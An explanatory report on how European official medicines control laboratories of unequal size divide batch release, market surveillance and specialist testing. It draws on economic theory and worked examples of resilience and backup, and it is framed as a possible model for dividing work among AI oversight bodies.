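# How European medicines control laboratories of unequal size divide specialist testing

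## What medicines control laboratories do and how they differ in size

An official medicines control laboratory (OMCL) is a public laboratory that tests medicines for a national authority, independently of the companies that make them. Almost 70 of these laboratories, in over 40 countries, belong to the General European OMCL Network (OMCL network). Its secretariat is the European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare (EDQM), a body of the Council of Europe. Some members are part of agencies with a thousand staff, while others employ a couple of dozen people, and one EU state has no laboratory in the network. The members share out the testing and accept one another's results, so a country can have a vaccine tested without owning the equipment. It is an open question whether AI overseers (public or independent bodies that evaluate AI systems or enforce rules on them) could split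 their work similarly, and the medicines network has thirty years of experience to draw on in answering it.

Manufacturers test their own products, and official medicines control laboratories add results from people with no stake in the sale. *Chargenprüfung als wesentliche Säule der Versorgung mit sicheren und wirksamen Impfstoffen* (Sediri-Schön, Lange and colleagues, 2022), an article on vaccine testing at Germany's Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, includes active substances, inactive ingredients and pools of blood plasma in these laboratories' remit. Much of their work is market surveillance, the testing of medicines already on sale. They also carry out batch release for vaccines and blood products, testing samples and reviewing the paperwork for each batch before the company may sell it.

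### One medicine, from selection to enforcement

No laboratory can test every product every year, so each has to choose which to test. Denmark uses a database to make the first selection. According to the Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual OMCL Report 2025* (2026), it scores medicines on factors such as the time since the last control, how much of the product people use, complaints from patients and professionals, and the findings of earlier tests and inspections. The agency can also select a product because it suspects a problem. In 2025 its inspectors asked for tests on one manufacturer's products because they had seen signs of trouble there.

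Laboratories get samples from wholesalers, companies, or inspectors, who have legal authority to take them during a visit. For a European study of lenalidomide, a blood cancer medicine, the Danish laboratory asked six companies for 29 finished products and 23 samples of the active substance.

A laboratory tests a finished product against the approved dossier, the file on which the authority based its authorisation. The dossier contains the specification (the permitted range for each property) and the test methods. The laboratory usually repeats only some of these tests. For lenalidomide capsules, the Danish chemists checked appearance, identity, active substance content and impurities. They tested uniformity of dosage only on the lowest strength and drug release only on the highest. The capsules passed every test, and the laboratory reported its results to the EDQM and its findings to the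 companies.

When a product fails, the consequences range from a remark to the company, through an enforcement notice, to an assessment for recall. The Danish laboratory refers possible recalls to another unit of the agency, which decides by weighing the defect against the risk of a shortage.

In 2025, 61.8% of Danish controls found at least one fault. Most faults concerned labelling, documentation came second, and none concerned the analytical results. Laboratory testing did help expose one of the documentation faults, which someone reading only the dossier could easily have missed. The reference standard for a product would not fully dissolve in the volume of solvent that the approved method prescribed. The company's own laboratory had already doubled the solvent without seeking approval, so it was releasing batches with a method that nobody had validated in that form, although the product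 itself was fine.

Batch release follows a stricter routine. The company sends samples of the batch, with its production and control records, to an official laboratory. The laboratory runs a short list of tests from a guideline for that type of product, reviews the records and issues a certificate, all within 60 days. As Sediri-Schön and colleagues explain, the laboratory usually tests at the same time as the manufacturer to avoid delaying supply. If the batch fails, every member of the batch release network learns of it. Members also learn when a company withdraws a failing batch before the procedure ends, which stops the company from submitting it to a second laboratory. In 2023 the laboratories evaluated about 11,900 batches of human vaccines and blood products, according to EDQM's *Quality & use of medicines*.

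### Product classes and the skills they need

Chemical medicines, the most familiar class, are small molecules, mostly in tablets, capsules and injections. The standard method for testing them is high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC), which pushes a dissolved sample through a packed column so that its components emerge at different times and a detector can measure each one. Gas chromatography with mass spectrometry (GC-MS) vaporises the sample, separates the components in a stream of gas and identifies them by the masses of their fragments. A dissolution test measures how fast a tablet or capsule releases its drug into liquid. In a potentiometric titration, the chemist adds a reagent until a jump in voltage marks the end of the reaction. A trained analyst can apply these techniques to different products, using each product's dossier as a guide.

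Biologicals, which are large molecules from living cells, are harder to test. One example is the antibody adalimumab, which treats arthritis by blocking an inflammatory protein called TNF-alpha. Having the right amount of protein does not prove that the medicine works, so the laboratory runs a cell assay, which exposes living cells to the medicine and measures their response. It also uses capillary electrophoresis, which separates proteins by size or charge with an electric field inside a very thin tube, and size-exclusion chromatography, a form of HPLC that separates molecules by size to reveal clumps and fragments. The Danish Medicines Agency ran a TNF-alpha cell assay and three other methods on six adalimumab products to check a draft European standard. Cell assays need staff who can keep cell cultures alive and consistent, which is a different skill from analytical chemistry.

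Vaccines and blood products are also biologicals, but their tests vary by product. For an mRNA vaccine against COVID-19, the laboratory checks appearance, identity, potency and whether the RNA is intact. Inactivated virus vaccines have no RNA check, and recombinant protein vaccines have a purity test. Older vaccines are tested with older methods, and Norway's laboratory still uses guinea pigs and mice. It also uses endotoxin tests, which detect fever-causing fragments of bacteria, and quantitative PCR, which copies a stretch of genetic material and uses the speed of copying to calculate the starting amount. For blood products, laboratories also screen plasma pools, the mixed donations from which companies make the medicine, for viruses such as hepatitis C. Specialised centres, which are laboratories that perform a type of test for several states, do much of the demanding work.

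Laboratories that test more batches can more easily spot problems with their methods. The Swiss laboratory analyses about 800 batches of immunoglobulin (antibodies from donated blood) a year, according to *赴挪威參加「歐洲總體官方藥品管制實驗室(OMCL)年會暨歐盟生物藥品批次放行(OCABR)網絡年會」* (鄧 and 侯, 2025), a report by two Taiwanese officials on the network's 2025 meeting in Oslo. When its staff plotted seven years of protein measurements on control samples, they found that the results rose and fell with the seasons, probably because of humidity in the room. A laboratory with a dozen batches a year would have struggled to see this pattern. The Swiss staff switched to another method in January 2025.

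Veterinary medicines cover most of the same range, and testing them also requires knowledge of animal disease. Some of the laboratories are veterinary institutes, including one in Poland that gave a talk at the network's May 2026 meeting on whether oral rabies vaccines withstand heat (PIWet-PIB, *31st OMCL Annual Meeting in Belgrade, Serbia*, 2026).

Radiopharmaceuticals are medicines that contain a radioactive substance and are used for scans and some cancer treatments. A laboratory that tests them needs shielding, radiation detectors and staff trained in radiation safety. It also has to work fast, because some of these products lose most of their activity within hours. Denmark ran the last laboratory in the network that tested them, until its government ended the work on 1 January 2025.

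An analyst testing a suspected illegal product has no dossier and often no reliable label. Police, customs and courts, among others, use the results, according to EDQM's *The European Network of Official Medicines Control Laboratories (OMCLs)*. The main tool is liquid chromatography with high-resolution mass spectrometry (LC-HRMS), which separates the components of a sample and weighs their molecules precisely enough to suggest a chemical formula. Miquel (2025), in *Fight against the counterfeiting of medicinal products in the OMCL Network*, lists two more techniques in which laboratories train one another. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) reveals a molecule's structure from how its atomic nuclei respond to radio waves in a strong magnetic field. X-ray powder diffraction (XRPD) identifies a crystalline powder from the pattern of X-rays it scatters.

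Demand for such work is uneven. The Danish laboratory tested only six suspected illegal products in 2025, four of which contained an undeclared drug, but it still had to develop a new screening method for semaglutide, the active substance in the diabetes medicine Ozempic. In December 2023, EDQM announced that a German laboratory in Karlsruhe had confirmed falsified batches of Ozempic.

### Three routes to market

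Who tests a medicine depends partly on how it got its authorisation.

A centrally authorised product has one approval for the whole EU, through the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The agency draws up a yearly list of these products for testing, and the EDQM coordinates the laboratories that test them. The 2023 list had 38 human medicines, six veterinary medicines and one active substance. A laboratory can test samples taken in another country. In 2025, Denmark sampled five centrally authorised products from its own market and checked their labels, while its biological laboratory ran potency and other tests for the shared programme.

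A jointly authorised product is approved in several states. Under the mutual recognition procedure (MRP), other states accept an approval that one state has already given. Under the decentralised procedure (DCP), a company applies to several states at once for a product that none has yet approved. Each of these states has a reason to test the medicine, so the laboratories plan and report their work through a shared database to avoid duplicating tests. According to the EDQM, 28 laboratories reported about 1,300 completed testing projects in 2023, and 3.4% of the projects had at least one result outside the specification. Denmark had no such results in 2025.

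Denmark sent six jointly authorised products to other countries' laboratories that year. When it samples such a product, it asks for an extra pack so that its own staff can check the label while another country's laboratory does the testing. A state's retained capacity is the skills and tasks it keeps when another state's laboratory does its testing.

A nationally authorised product is approved in only one state. No other authority has the same reason to examine it, so testing is left to that state's own laboratory or another it can persuade to help.

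### Recognition, accreditation and the network

This sharing depends on mutual recognition of results, the duty or agreement to accept another state's official test result without repeating the test. The duty is strongest for batch release. Milne (2025), in *EU OMCL network experience contributes to method implementation and reduced animal use*, explains that an EU member state may require batch release but must recognise the result if another member state has already done the work. One certificate is therefore enough for every EU market that requires one.

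A state will accept an unfamiliar laboratory's result more readily if it has grounds to trust that laboratory. One ground is accreditation, in which an outside body checks a laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. Denmark's laboratory has been accredited since 1995. The network also runs its own audits, in which staff from other official laboratories inspect a member laboratory. Current network policy treats accreditation and these audits as equivalent, but the World Health Organization does not regard national accreditation as enough for its own recognition scheme. 鄧 and 侯 report that 17 of the 51 laboratories in the EU and the wider European Economic Area (EEA) had national accreditation but no valid attestation from a network audit. A third check is the proficiency test, in which laboratories analyse the same sample and an organiser compares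 their results.

The European Commission and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, decided to create the network on 26 May 1994. The EDQM began building it as technical secretariat in 1995. The EDQM coordinates the joint programmes and runs the audits, proficiency tests, training and databases. Each year it agrees the content of the programmes with the national authorities and, where relevant, the EMA.

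In March 2025 the network had 68 members from 42 countries, by Miquel's count. The countries were 26 of the 27 EU states (all but Malta), Norway, Switzerland, seven other European countries and seven from further afield, such as Canada and Singapore. Egypt joined that July, bringing the total to 69 laboratories from 43 countries, according to GMP Publishing's *EDQM*. Not every programme is open to all members. EDQM's web page *OMCL* separates general activities, such as proficiency tests and audits, from the programmes for centrally authorised products, jointly authorised products and batch release, which it describes as limited to the EU and the EEA.

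### How unequal the laboratories are

Comparable staff figures are scarce because many laboratories belong to a larger agency that reports only its total staff. For example, the annual report of the French medicines agency ANSM (Holué, Izso and Levaché, 2026) lists 1,088 staff for the whole agency, most of whom may not work in a laboratory.

| Type | Country | Staff | What the figure covers | Source |
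|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large institute | France | 1,088 (31 December 2025) | Whole parent agency | Holué and colleagues |
| Middle-sized laboratory | Denmark | 32 full-time equivalents, 34 people (2025) | Laboratory alone; the parent agency has about 650 employees | Danish Medicines Agency |
| Small laboratory | Norway | 22 (May 2025) | Laboratory alone; nine customs staff share the premises | 鄧 and 侯 |
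| No laboratory in the network | Malta | 0 (March 2025) | No member laboratory | Miquel |

The French row is not directly comparable with the Danish and Norwegian ones. The Danish laboratory employs about one in twenty of its agency's staff, but the French proportion may be different. Output is a better guide to France's importance. ANSM (2026) reports that France has released more vaccine batches than any other European country for nearly 15 years, and has ranked fourth for blood products since 2023.

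Staff numbers are also a poor guide to what a laboratory can do. Norway's laboratory, with 22 people, tested 174 vaccine batches from five manufacturers in 2024. Denmark's has about 50% more staff, but they cover chemistry, biology and general regulatory tasks, and the regulatory team spent part of 2025 checking whether package leaflets were online and readable. Not every state has a laboratory just for medicines. In Cyprus, the State General Laboratory tests human and veterinary medicines for the health and agriculture ministries. Other states have more than one medicines laboratory, and the EU and EEA have 51 across 30 states. Germany has both the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut for vaccines and the Karlsruhe laboratory that examined the Ozempic, so some of the division of labour is within countries.

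## The theoretical case for specialising and the risk it creates

### Fixed costs

A cell assay needs incubators, a cell line and trained staff, whether the laboratory tests five batches a year or five hundred. A small country has to spread these fixed costs over few samples. Suppose, using invented figures, that a team and its equipment cost €500,000 a year and each sample adds €500 in materials. The cost per sample is then €25,500 at 20 samples a year, but €1,500 at 500. This fall in unit cost, which economists call an economy of scale, is the simplest reason for several countries to share a laboratory.

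A small country may lack the capacity to regulate medicines even if it is rich. *Addressing the challenges of regulatory systems strengthening in small states* (Preston, Freitas Dias and colleagues, 2020) sorted the 35 member states of the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) into four groups by how complete their systems for regulating medicines were. Countries with smaller populations and smaller total economies had less capacity, but capacity did not seem to follow income per head, since many countries in the two weakest groups were upper-middle or high-income. A regulator needs enough people and money to function, and a prosperous island may have too little of both. The comparison covers whole regulatory systems, so it is only indirect evidence about laboratories. However, Preston and colleagues, who work for PAHO, also tell small states that a national laboratory is "not indispensable"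 and that they can outsource or share testing. PAHO's *Toolkit for the Establishment of a Medical Products Regulatory System* (2025) still gives that advice, and recommends formal agreements with foreign authorities or regional bodies that run accredited laboratories.

Staff are a fixed cost too. *Small States and Bureaucracy* (Randma-Liiv, 2002) reviews research on states with fewer than two million people. These states need most of the kinds of specialist that large states need, but fewer of each, and often have too little work to fill a specialist's week. The state then pays for idle time or gives the specialist other duties. EU membership adds to the demands on small states. Luxembourg has 28,875 civil servants, according to *How size matters*, an article in the Luxembourg magazine *forum*. That is not many more than the small German state of Saarland has, yet Luxembourg must implement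 the same EU law as Germany.

Stigler (1951) argued in *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market* that firms may keep doing a task that a specialist could do more cheaply because the whole industry's demand is too small to keep a specialist in business. As the industry grows, it can support a specialist, and the firms drop the task. If the industry later shrinks, the specialists fail and the surviving firms have to take the task back.

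The size of a medicines laboratory's market is the number of samples for which other authorities will accept its results. Mutual recognition enlarges that market, and for batch release it lets one vaccine laboratory serve the whole EU.

### Comparative advantage

Economies of scale explain why there should be few centres, but not which laboratory should do what. A large institute might be better than a small one at everything. Ricardo showed in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) that both could still gain from dividing the work. In his example, England needs 100 workers for a year to make a quantity of cloth and 120 to make a quantity of wine. Portugal needs 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine. If each country makes both, they use 390 workers. If England makes all the cloth (200 workers) and Portugal all the wine (160), they use 360 for the same output. Portugal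 gains by importing cloth, even though it could make the cloth with fewer workers than England, because its advantage over England is larger in wine.

This is comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do the work in which its lead is greatest or its lag is smallest. Ricardo illustrated it in a footnote about two men who both make shoes and hats. One is better at both trades, by a third in shoes and a fifth in hats, so he should make only shoes and leave the hats to the other.

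A small laboratory can therefore be useful to a network without being the best at anything. If it tests routine tablets for a large institute, the institute has more time to test vaccines. But the argument fits laboratories less well than it fits cloth and wine, because a chromatographer cannot quickly switch to running cell assays. The gain comes over years, as the large institute changes whom it hires and what it buys.

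Official laboratories do trade in something like this way. According to the Danish Medicines Agency's web page *Laboratory control*, the agency sends medicines abroad for testing and in return tests for other members where its own expertise is highest. This differs slightly from Ricardo's rule, which depends on what a laboratory gives up when it takes on a test. A network would understandably go by expertise, since it is much easier to see than forgone work.

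### Irregular demand and the need for practice

Some tests are hard to staff because samples arrive unpredictably. Suppose six hypothetical states each receive an average of six suspected illegal products a year, at random and independently. The yearly number in each state then has a standard deviation of about 2.4 (the square root of six). To cover two standard deviations above the average, each state's laboratory needs capacity for about 11 products, or 66 across all six. A shared laboratory would receive 36 on average, with a standard deviation of six, and would need capacity for only 48, because busy years in some states would usually be partly offset by quieter years in others. The saving disappears if the same falsified medicine turns up in all six states at once, which is when they most need the laboratory.

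Teams also need samples to stay in practice. The evidence for this comes from medical diagnosis. *Accreditation, setting and experience as indicators to assure quality* (Tack, Schuuring and colleagues, 2018) analysed seven years of trials in which laboratories looked for gene changes that guide cancer treatment. It grouped the laboratories into five bands by yearly volume, from under 10 samples to 500 or more. For the gene KRAS, each step up a band was associated with 28% fewer errors. If that rate held across all four steps, the busiest laboratories would make about a quarter as many errors as the least busy (0.72⁴ = 0.27). For another gene, EGFR, busier laboratories were more likely to pass the trial, but volume was not linked to the error rate.

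For *External quality assessment of malaria microscopy* (2011), Mukadi, Gillet and colleagues sent blood slides to laboratories in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and received 174 sets of results. Only about a quarter of the laboratories read all three diagnostic slides correctly. Laboratories that processed more samples each month did better, while recent training made no detectable difference.

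Both studies link practice with accuracy, but they don't prove that practice causes accuracy, because good laboratories may attract more work. They also don't give a minimum number of samples for competence, and that number might be different for a medicines laboratory. Even so, the link between practice and accuracy probably holds for drug analysis too.

A lone specialist also has nobody nearby who can spot a mistake. Randma-Liiv notes that where a country has only one or two experts in a field, no one local is qualified to judge them, and some have got away with poor work. Another risk is that a whole unit can collapse when one person leaves. A team of five working on one technique is safer on both counts than five people with a technique each.

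*Small states as poster children of robust governance* (Randma-Liiv and Sarapuu, 2025) argues that small administrations cope well with turbulence partly because their staff do several jobs. A laboratory that specialises in one technique loses some of this flexibility, because it has fewer people it can move when demand shifts.

### Six states and four techniques

In an invented example, six states each need four techniques, and each technique needs a team of five. If every state keeps every technique, the states employ 6 × 4 × 5 = 120 people in total. With one centre per technique serving all six states, they employ 4 × 5 = 20, and with two centres per technique, 40.

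Suppose each centre has a 5% chance of closing in any year, independently of the others. With one centre per technique, the chance of keeping all four techniques through the year is 0.95⁴ = 0.815, so the chance of losing at least one is 18.5%. With two centres per technique, a technique is lost only if both close, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The chance of keeping all four is then 0.9975⁴ = 0.990, and the chance of losing at least one is about 1%.

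On these assumptions, a second centre is well worth the extra staff. Adding 20 staff cuts the risk by more than 17 percentage points, while adding another 80 can remove only the one remaining percentage point. The EDQM also advises having at least two laboratories.

Assuming that centres close independently is optimistic, however, because finance ministries tend to cut budgets in the same years. Suppose that each centre has a 32% chance of closing in one bad year out of ten and a 2% chance in each of the other nine. The average is still 5% (0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2%). In a bad year, the probability that both centres for a given technique close is 0.32² = 0.102, and the chance of losing at least one of the four techniques is 1 − 0.898⁴, or about 35%. In a normal year, the chance of losing at least one is 0.16%. The average across all years is 3.7%, nearly four times the earlier figure.

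| Centres per technique | Total staff | Yearly chance of losing a technique, independent closures | The same, with one bad budget year in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18.5% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 40 | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 60 | 0.05% | 1.3% |
| 6 (every state) | 120 | about 1 in 16 million | 0.04% |

Bad years slightly reduce the risk for single centres, because closures bunch together and more years pass without any, but they make a backup much less useful. A second centre makes the loss of a technique about 19 times less likely when closures are independent, but only four times less likely when there are bad years. Putting the two centres under different governments, or at least different budgets, helps keep them from closing together.

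When one of a pair of centres closes, the states also need to replace it, even though the other can still do the test. With independent closures over ten years, the chance of losing a technique at some point is 9.5% (1 − 0.9975⁴⁰) if the states replace each closed centre before the next year begins. If they replace none, each centre has a 40% chance of closing within the decade, each pair has a 16% chance of closing completely, and the chance of losing at least one of the four techniques is about 50%. Not replacing closed centres therefore removes most of the protection that a second centre gives.

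The staffing figures are based on the assumption that five people can handle the samples from all six states. If each state's samples keep two analysts busy, a technique needs 12 people whether they work in one team or two, so a second team adds no cost. Backup is expensive only for techniques with little demand, which are also the ones where splitting the work leaves each team short of practice. If each state sends 20 samples a year, splitting the work between two centres gives each 60 instead of 120, which would put them in a lower band in Tack and colleagues' study.

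### What sharing costs

When laboratories specialise, samples have to travel. Mukadi and colleagues' slides took a median of nine days, and as many as 67, to reach Congolese laboratories from within the same country. European couriers are faster, but some radiopharmaceuticals decay too quickly to be sent even by courier.

The states also have to agree on whose samples to test first. The economics paper *On the Number and Size of Nations* weighs the economies of scale in a large jurisdiction against the difficulty of serving a more diverse population. Shared laboratories face a similar trade-off. A country with a vaccine factory wants fast batch release, while a neighbour with a counterfeiting problem wants the same staff to screen seized pills.

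*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) models how two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, split the cost of defence when each one's armed forces protect both. Each buys defence until one more unit is worth no more to it than the unit costs. Big Atlantis values defence more, so it buys more. In the simplest version, Little Atlantis then already has more protection than it would have bought alone, and buys none. Olson and Zeckhauser found a milder form of this free riding in NATO. In 1964 the larger economies generally spent a larger share of their income on defence (a rank correlation of 0.49), from 9.0% in the United States to 1.7% in Luxembourg. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%, because a country contributes more when it also gets something for itself from the spending, and Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola.

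The model also predicts that allies will buy too little in total. Imagine that a survey of one medicine costs €10,000 and is worth €4,000 to the largest of six states and €2,000 to each of the others. The total benefit would be €14,000, but no state would pay for the survey alone. Olson and Zeckhauser's remedy is to divide the cost of each additional purchase in proportion to the benefit each ally receives from it. The largest state would pay about €2,860 and the others about €1,430 each, and every state would gain more than it paid.

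How far this applies depends on the kind of testing. Once a laboratory has tested a medicine sold in all six states, the other five can read the result for free, so each state has a reason to wait for another to do the testing. Testing a sample for one particular state is an ordinary service, which the laboratory can refuse or charge for. Some large states still provide it for free. Australia's regulator, the TGA, tests medicines for Pacific island countries and Timor-Leste with money from the Australian foreign ministry. This fits the prediction that large members carry more of the burden, although it is also foreign aid.

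Olson and Zeckhauser thought that small allies usually have the better bargaining position, because a large ally hurts itself more by withdrawing. In a laboratory network, the advantage may go to the laboratory with the only working method, whatever the size of its country. Stigler expected the first specialist in a task to have a monopoly, but to charge no more than customers would spend doing the task themselves. This limit on price weakens with time. A state that has gone ten years without a cell laboratory can refuse the specialist's terms only by hiring and training a new team, and its medicines go untested in the meantime.

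Such a state may also lose the ability to tell good work from bad. The problem Randma-Liiv describes with a lone domestic expert recurs with a foreign supplier, because nobody at home can question the report. Accreditation and audits help, but they rely on somebody else's judgement instead of the state's own. A second centre gives the state another result to compare. PAHO makes the related point that reports of side effects lose their value and can damage public trust if a country collects them but has no trained staff to analyse them. The same applies to test results, so the capacity a state keeps must include people who can choose what to test, understand the results and act on them.

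### Regional hubs in Africa

*Innovation in laboratory testing approaches to oversee Africa's local production* (Harris, Ndmondo-Sigonda and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to Africa, which plans to make far more of its own medicines. African countries produce about 1% of the vaccines they need, and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention wants to raise that to 60% by 2040. A country that makes vaccines must be able to release them batch by batch. In May 2023, only Egypt and South Africa had regulators that met the World Health Organization's (WHO) standard for overseeing vaccine production. Of the ten countries that Harris and colleagues compare, six had a laboratory with WHO approval for testing medicines, but only South Africa had one for vaccines.

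They support a plan for regional "hubs" that would each test for several "spoke" countries. Country A would test a vaccine made in country B, B would approve it based on A's results, and A, C and D could eventually import it on the same basis. Each regional bloc would have at least one accredited laboratory with the right tests for its members' products, and the hubs would form partnerships with the producing countries.

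The case for specialising rests on fixed costs and duplication. Harris and colleagues acknowledge the obstacles. Some national laws may not allow a regulator to rely on foreign results, money has been short, and governments may worry about waiting longer for an answer. They discuss laboratory closure less. "At least one" laboratory per bloc could mean exactly one, which corresponds to the 18.5% row of the invented example unless another bloc's hub can run the same tests.

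The proposal is weak evidence because it is a commentary, with no estimate of what the hubs would cost or save and no results from a working hub. It also cites the European network as a model, so it cannot count as independent support for the European approach.

Two African precedents are more concrete, though neither involves batch release. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries sent positive samples to sequencing laboratories in Senegal, Nigeria and South Africa, according to *Strengthening diagnostic capacity in Africa as a key pillar of public health*. *Optimizing the East African Community’s Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative in 2020–2022* describes a joint study of just over 200 antibiotic samples that led to the recall of one batch. Joint testing can therefore catch a bad medicine, but one recall does not show whether a hub would do so more cheaply or reliably than national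 laboratories.

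## How the network's rules assign work to specialised laboratories

EU law requires states to accept one another's batch release certificates, but it largely leaves open which laboratory does the testing. Companies, laboratories and the EDQM decide that among themselves, and how they decide depends on the kind of medicine and how it was authorised.

### The general network and the restricted networks

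In Europe, national authorities nominate the laboratories that join the network. Laboratories elsewhere can become associate members. Activities open to every member include training, research on methods and joint market surveillance studies.

Four restricted networks operate inside the general one, covering batch release for human medicines, batch release for veterinary medicines, centrally authorised products and jointly authorised products. According to Milne, each has its own terms of reference, advisory group and work programme, and includes only some of the general network's laboratories. Participation requires both EU or EEA membership and specific competence. A laboratory in Singapore would not qualify as a full participant in batch release even if its cell assays were very good, and an EU laboratory that only tests tablets would have little to contribute.

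All members work to a common quality system that builds on ISO/IEC 17025, according to EDQM's *Preface and Notes for Use of OMCL QMS Documents* (2023). EDQM's *Quality Management Programme* explains that one purpose of this system is to bring laboratories to a standard at which they can recognise each other's results. For most kinds of testing, the network has set mutual recognition as its own goal, and its terms of reference include an annex on it, but for batch release EU law requires recognition.

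### What the law requires for batch release

The duty to accept another state's batch release comes from Article 114 of Directive 2001/83/EC, an EU law on human medicines. EDQM's *EU Administrative Procedure for Official Control Authority Batch Release* (2024) sets out how authorities apply it. Once one EU or EEA state has released a batch, the others may not repeat the batch release tests or ask for more information about the batch, such as the manufacturer's production records.

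The company sends a copy of the certificate to every country where it plans to sell the batch, with a form giving marketing details. It can start selling in a country if the authority there raises no objection within seven working days.

States apply this duty in slightly different ways. In Germany, every vaccine batch needs a release from the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut. The institute must by law grant it if another EU state's authority has tested the batch and found it satisfactory, but the company still has to apply for it, as Sediri-Schön and colleagues explain. Finland asks for the certificate and the marketing form, according to the government portal Suomi.fi. Austria accepts certificates from the EU, the EEA and Switzerland, provided that the approval in the country of release matches the Austrian product specification, according to *Batch release*, a page by the Austrian medicines authority,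 BASG. This condition makes sense because a certificate only confirms that a batch complies with a particular authorisation, and two countries may have approved the same product with different limits.

For vaccines, the law gives some priority to the country of manufacture. If that country requires batch release, its own laboratory would normally test the batches sold there, although the country can choose to accept a certificate from elsewhere. If it does not require batch release, a laboratory in any other member state can test the batch for the whole EU. Countries with vaccine factories are therefore likely to keep vaccine laboratories, since the work comes to them by default. The paragraph on blood products gives the country of manufacture no such priority.

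A state that has doubts about a batch released on a foreign certificate can sample that batch after it goes on sale and test it as part of market surveillance. It can also ask for "Phase 2" testing, in which the releasing laboratories temporarily add extra tests to the usual ones. A national authority, a laboratory or an inspectorate can request these tests but has to tell the network why. Good reasons include side effects, a critical inspection report or a move to a new factory. A country with no vaccine laboratory can therefore influence what the specialised laboratories test, provided it has staff who notice the problem.

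A laboratory cannot withdraw a certificate it has issued. If a serious defect later leads to a recall, the laboratory can send a notice that nobody should use the certificate to distribute the batch any longer.

### Finding laboratories for a new vaccine

Under the EDQM's procedure, the company submits its samples to "an" official laboratory in the EU, so the choice is formally the company's. In practice, it needs a laboratory that can run the right tests, and setting up those tests may take months. The EDQM helps to match companies with laboratories, a process Milne described in December 2025.

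The EDQM first looks for potentially competent laboratories by asking the network and searching its databases, then gives the manufacturer a list of contacts. It also has a downloadable list of laboratories and their competencies, but strongly recommends asking each laboratory about its current competence and capacity.

Next, the manufacturer contacts the laboratories, ideally well before the product is due on the market. It supplies its standard operating procedures (written instructions for each test), the critical reagents and the reference material that the laboratory will compare its samples with. It also forecasts when it will need the first tests and how many batches it expects to make each year, so that the laboratory can plan its staffing.

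Milne recommends that the company meet all the laboratories together so that they can learn from each other. The laboratories can then start one after the other. The first sets up the method, and staff from the second can visit to see the test in use before they begin. This ensures that at least one laboratory is ready, whereas two that start together could get stuck on the same problem. If many laboratories need a technique, as with cell assays, the network can organise a training course.

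A laboratory that takes over a manufacturer's validated method only has to verify that the method works in its own facilities. It does not have to repeat the validation, which is the proof that the method measures what it is supposed to measure. This is especially important when a cell assay replaces an animal test, because the laboratory does not need to repeat the animal test for comparison. A laboratory that develops its own method does have to validate it, which may include some comparison with the old method. Adding a second laboratory therefore takes less work if it uses the manufacturer's method, but both laboratories would then share any flaw in that method.

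When manufacturers of COVID-19 vaccines started looking for laboratories, the EDQM coordinated information on which ones had the necessary methods and capacity, according to Sediri-Schön and colleagues. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut took on the mRNA and adenovirus vaccines, and set up and validated its release tests before the EU authorised them. The EU authorised the first vaccine, BioNTech's Comirnaty, on 21 December 2020, and the institute released the first batches two days later. This account comes from the institute's own staff, but the dates are hard to explain unless methods were transferred well in advance. It is less clear how often laboratories prepare this early for ordinary products, since Milne's steps are recommendations and the pandemic gave everyone an unusual incentive to hurry.

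### Two laboratories, one certificate

The network aims to have at least two laboratories that can release each product, but each batch goes to only one of them. Milne sums up the second rule as one batch, one test and one certificate. This rule saves work, and it spares animals where a test still uses them.

Companies as well as laboratories are advised to arrange backup. The EDQM's procedure recommends that a company "interact regularly with more than one" laboratory for a given product, to ensure coverage and spare capacity. Sediri-Schön and colleagues report similar advice that applicants name a second laboratory, to protect the supply chain if testing capacity runs short.

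A backup laboratory needs to test the product regularly, because one that set up the method three years ago and has tested nothing since may have lost its trained analyst and let its reagents expire. To keep both laboratories in practice, a company has to divide its batches between them. If it makes 40 batches a year, it could send 30 to one laboratory and 10 to the other, so that both stay familiar with the product and no batch is tested twice.

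Neither the EDQM's procedure nor Milne presents the second laboratory as compulsory. A company with a best-selling vaccine has a good commercial reason to arrange one, because a closed laboratory could hold up its sales. The reason is weaker for a product that sells little, and a company might decide that a second transfer of methods is not worthwhile. Patients who depend on such a product would then rely on a single laboratory. Leaving backup largely to companies is therefore a weakness, because their losses from a shortage may be much smaller than the harm to patients.

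### A yearly programme for centrally authorised products

The surveillance programme for centrally authorised products leaves out vaccines and blood products because batch release covers them before sale. The programme typically tests 50 to 60 other products a year, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Sampling and testing*. It has replaced separate national testing systems for these medicines.

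The EMA sponsors and has overall responsibility for the programme, under a contract with the EDQM dating from June 1999. EDQM's *CAP Sampling & Testing Programme* notes that the yearly list originally included each product three years after its approval. Since 2009, the partners have chosen products by risk.

Planning takes most of the calendar year before testing. The EMA drafts a list and sends it to the EDQM and an advisory group from the network. The agency's scientific committees must adopt the list by July, and the EMA and the EDQM sign an agreement letter before October, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Sampling and testing of CAPs* (2024). National inspectors collect the samples, usually in three countries, and the EDQM allocates them to laboratories.

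A chemical product normally goes to one laboratory and a biological product to two. The questions and answers in the European Medicines Agency's *Sampling and testing* list competency, expertise and equipment as the grounds for choosing laboratories. Using two laboratories for biologicals is a welcome precaution because cell assays are much harder to run consistently, and it also keeps a second team in practice.

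Biosimilars, which are biological medicines that closely resemble one already on the market, have a separate programme with more detailed rules. The network develops a common method for all brands of the same active substance, instead of testing each brand with its manufacturer's method. One laboratory, the "scientific advisor", leads this work, and a second laboratory joins it for the testing.

Under EDQM's *Sampling and Testing of Centrally Authorised Products* (2018), the EDQM sends all the laboratories a questionnaire and selects the scientific advisor from the volunteers. It considers:

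- whether the laboratory helped to develop the European standard or a reference preparation for the molecule;
- whether it has tested the product before;
- whether it assessed the product's application for approval;
- how many of the proposed tests it can perform, especially the test of biological activity;
- whose turn it is, so that the work is shared fairly.

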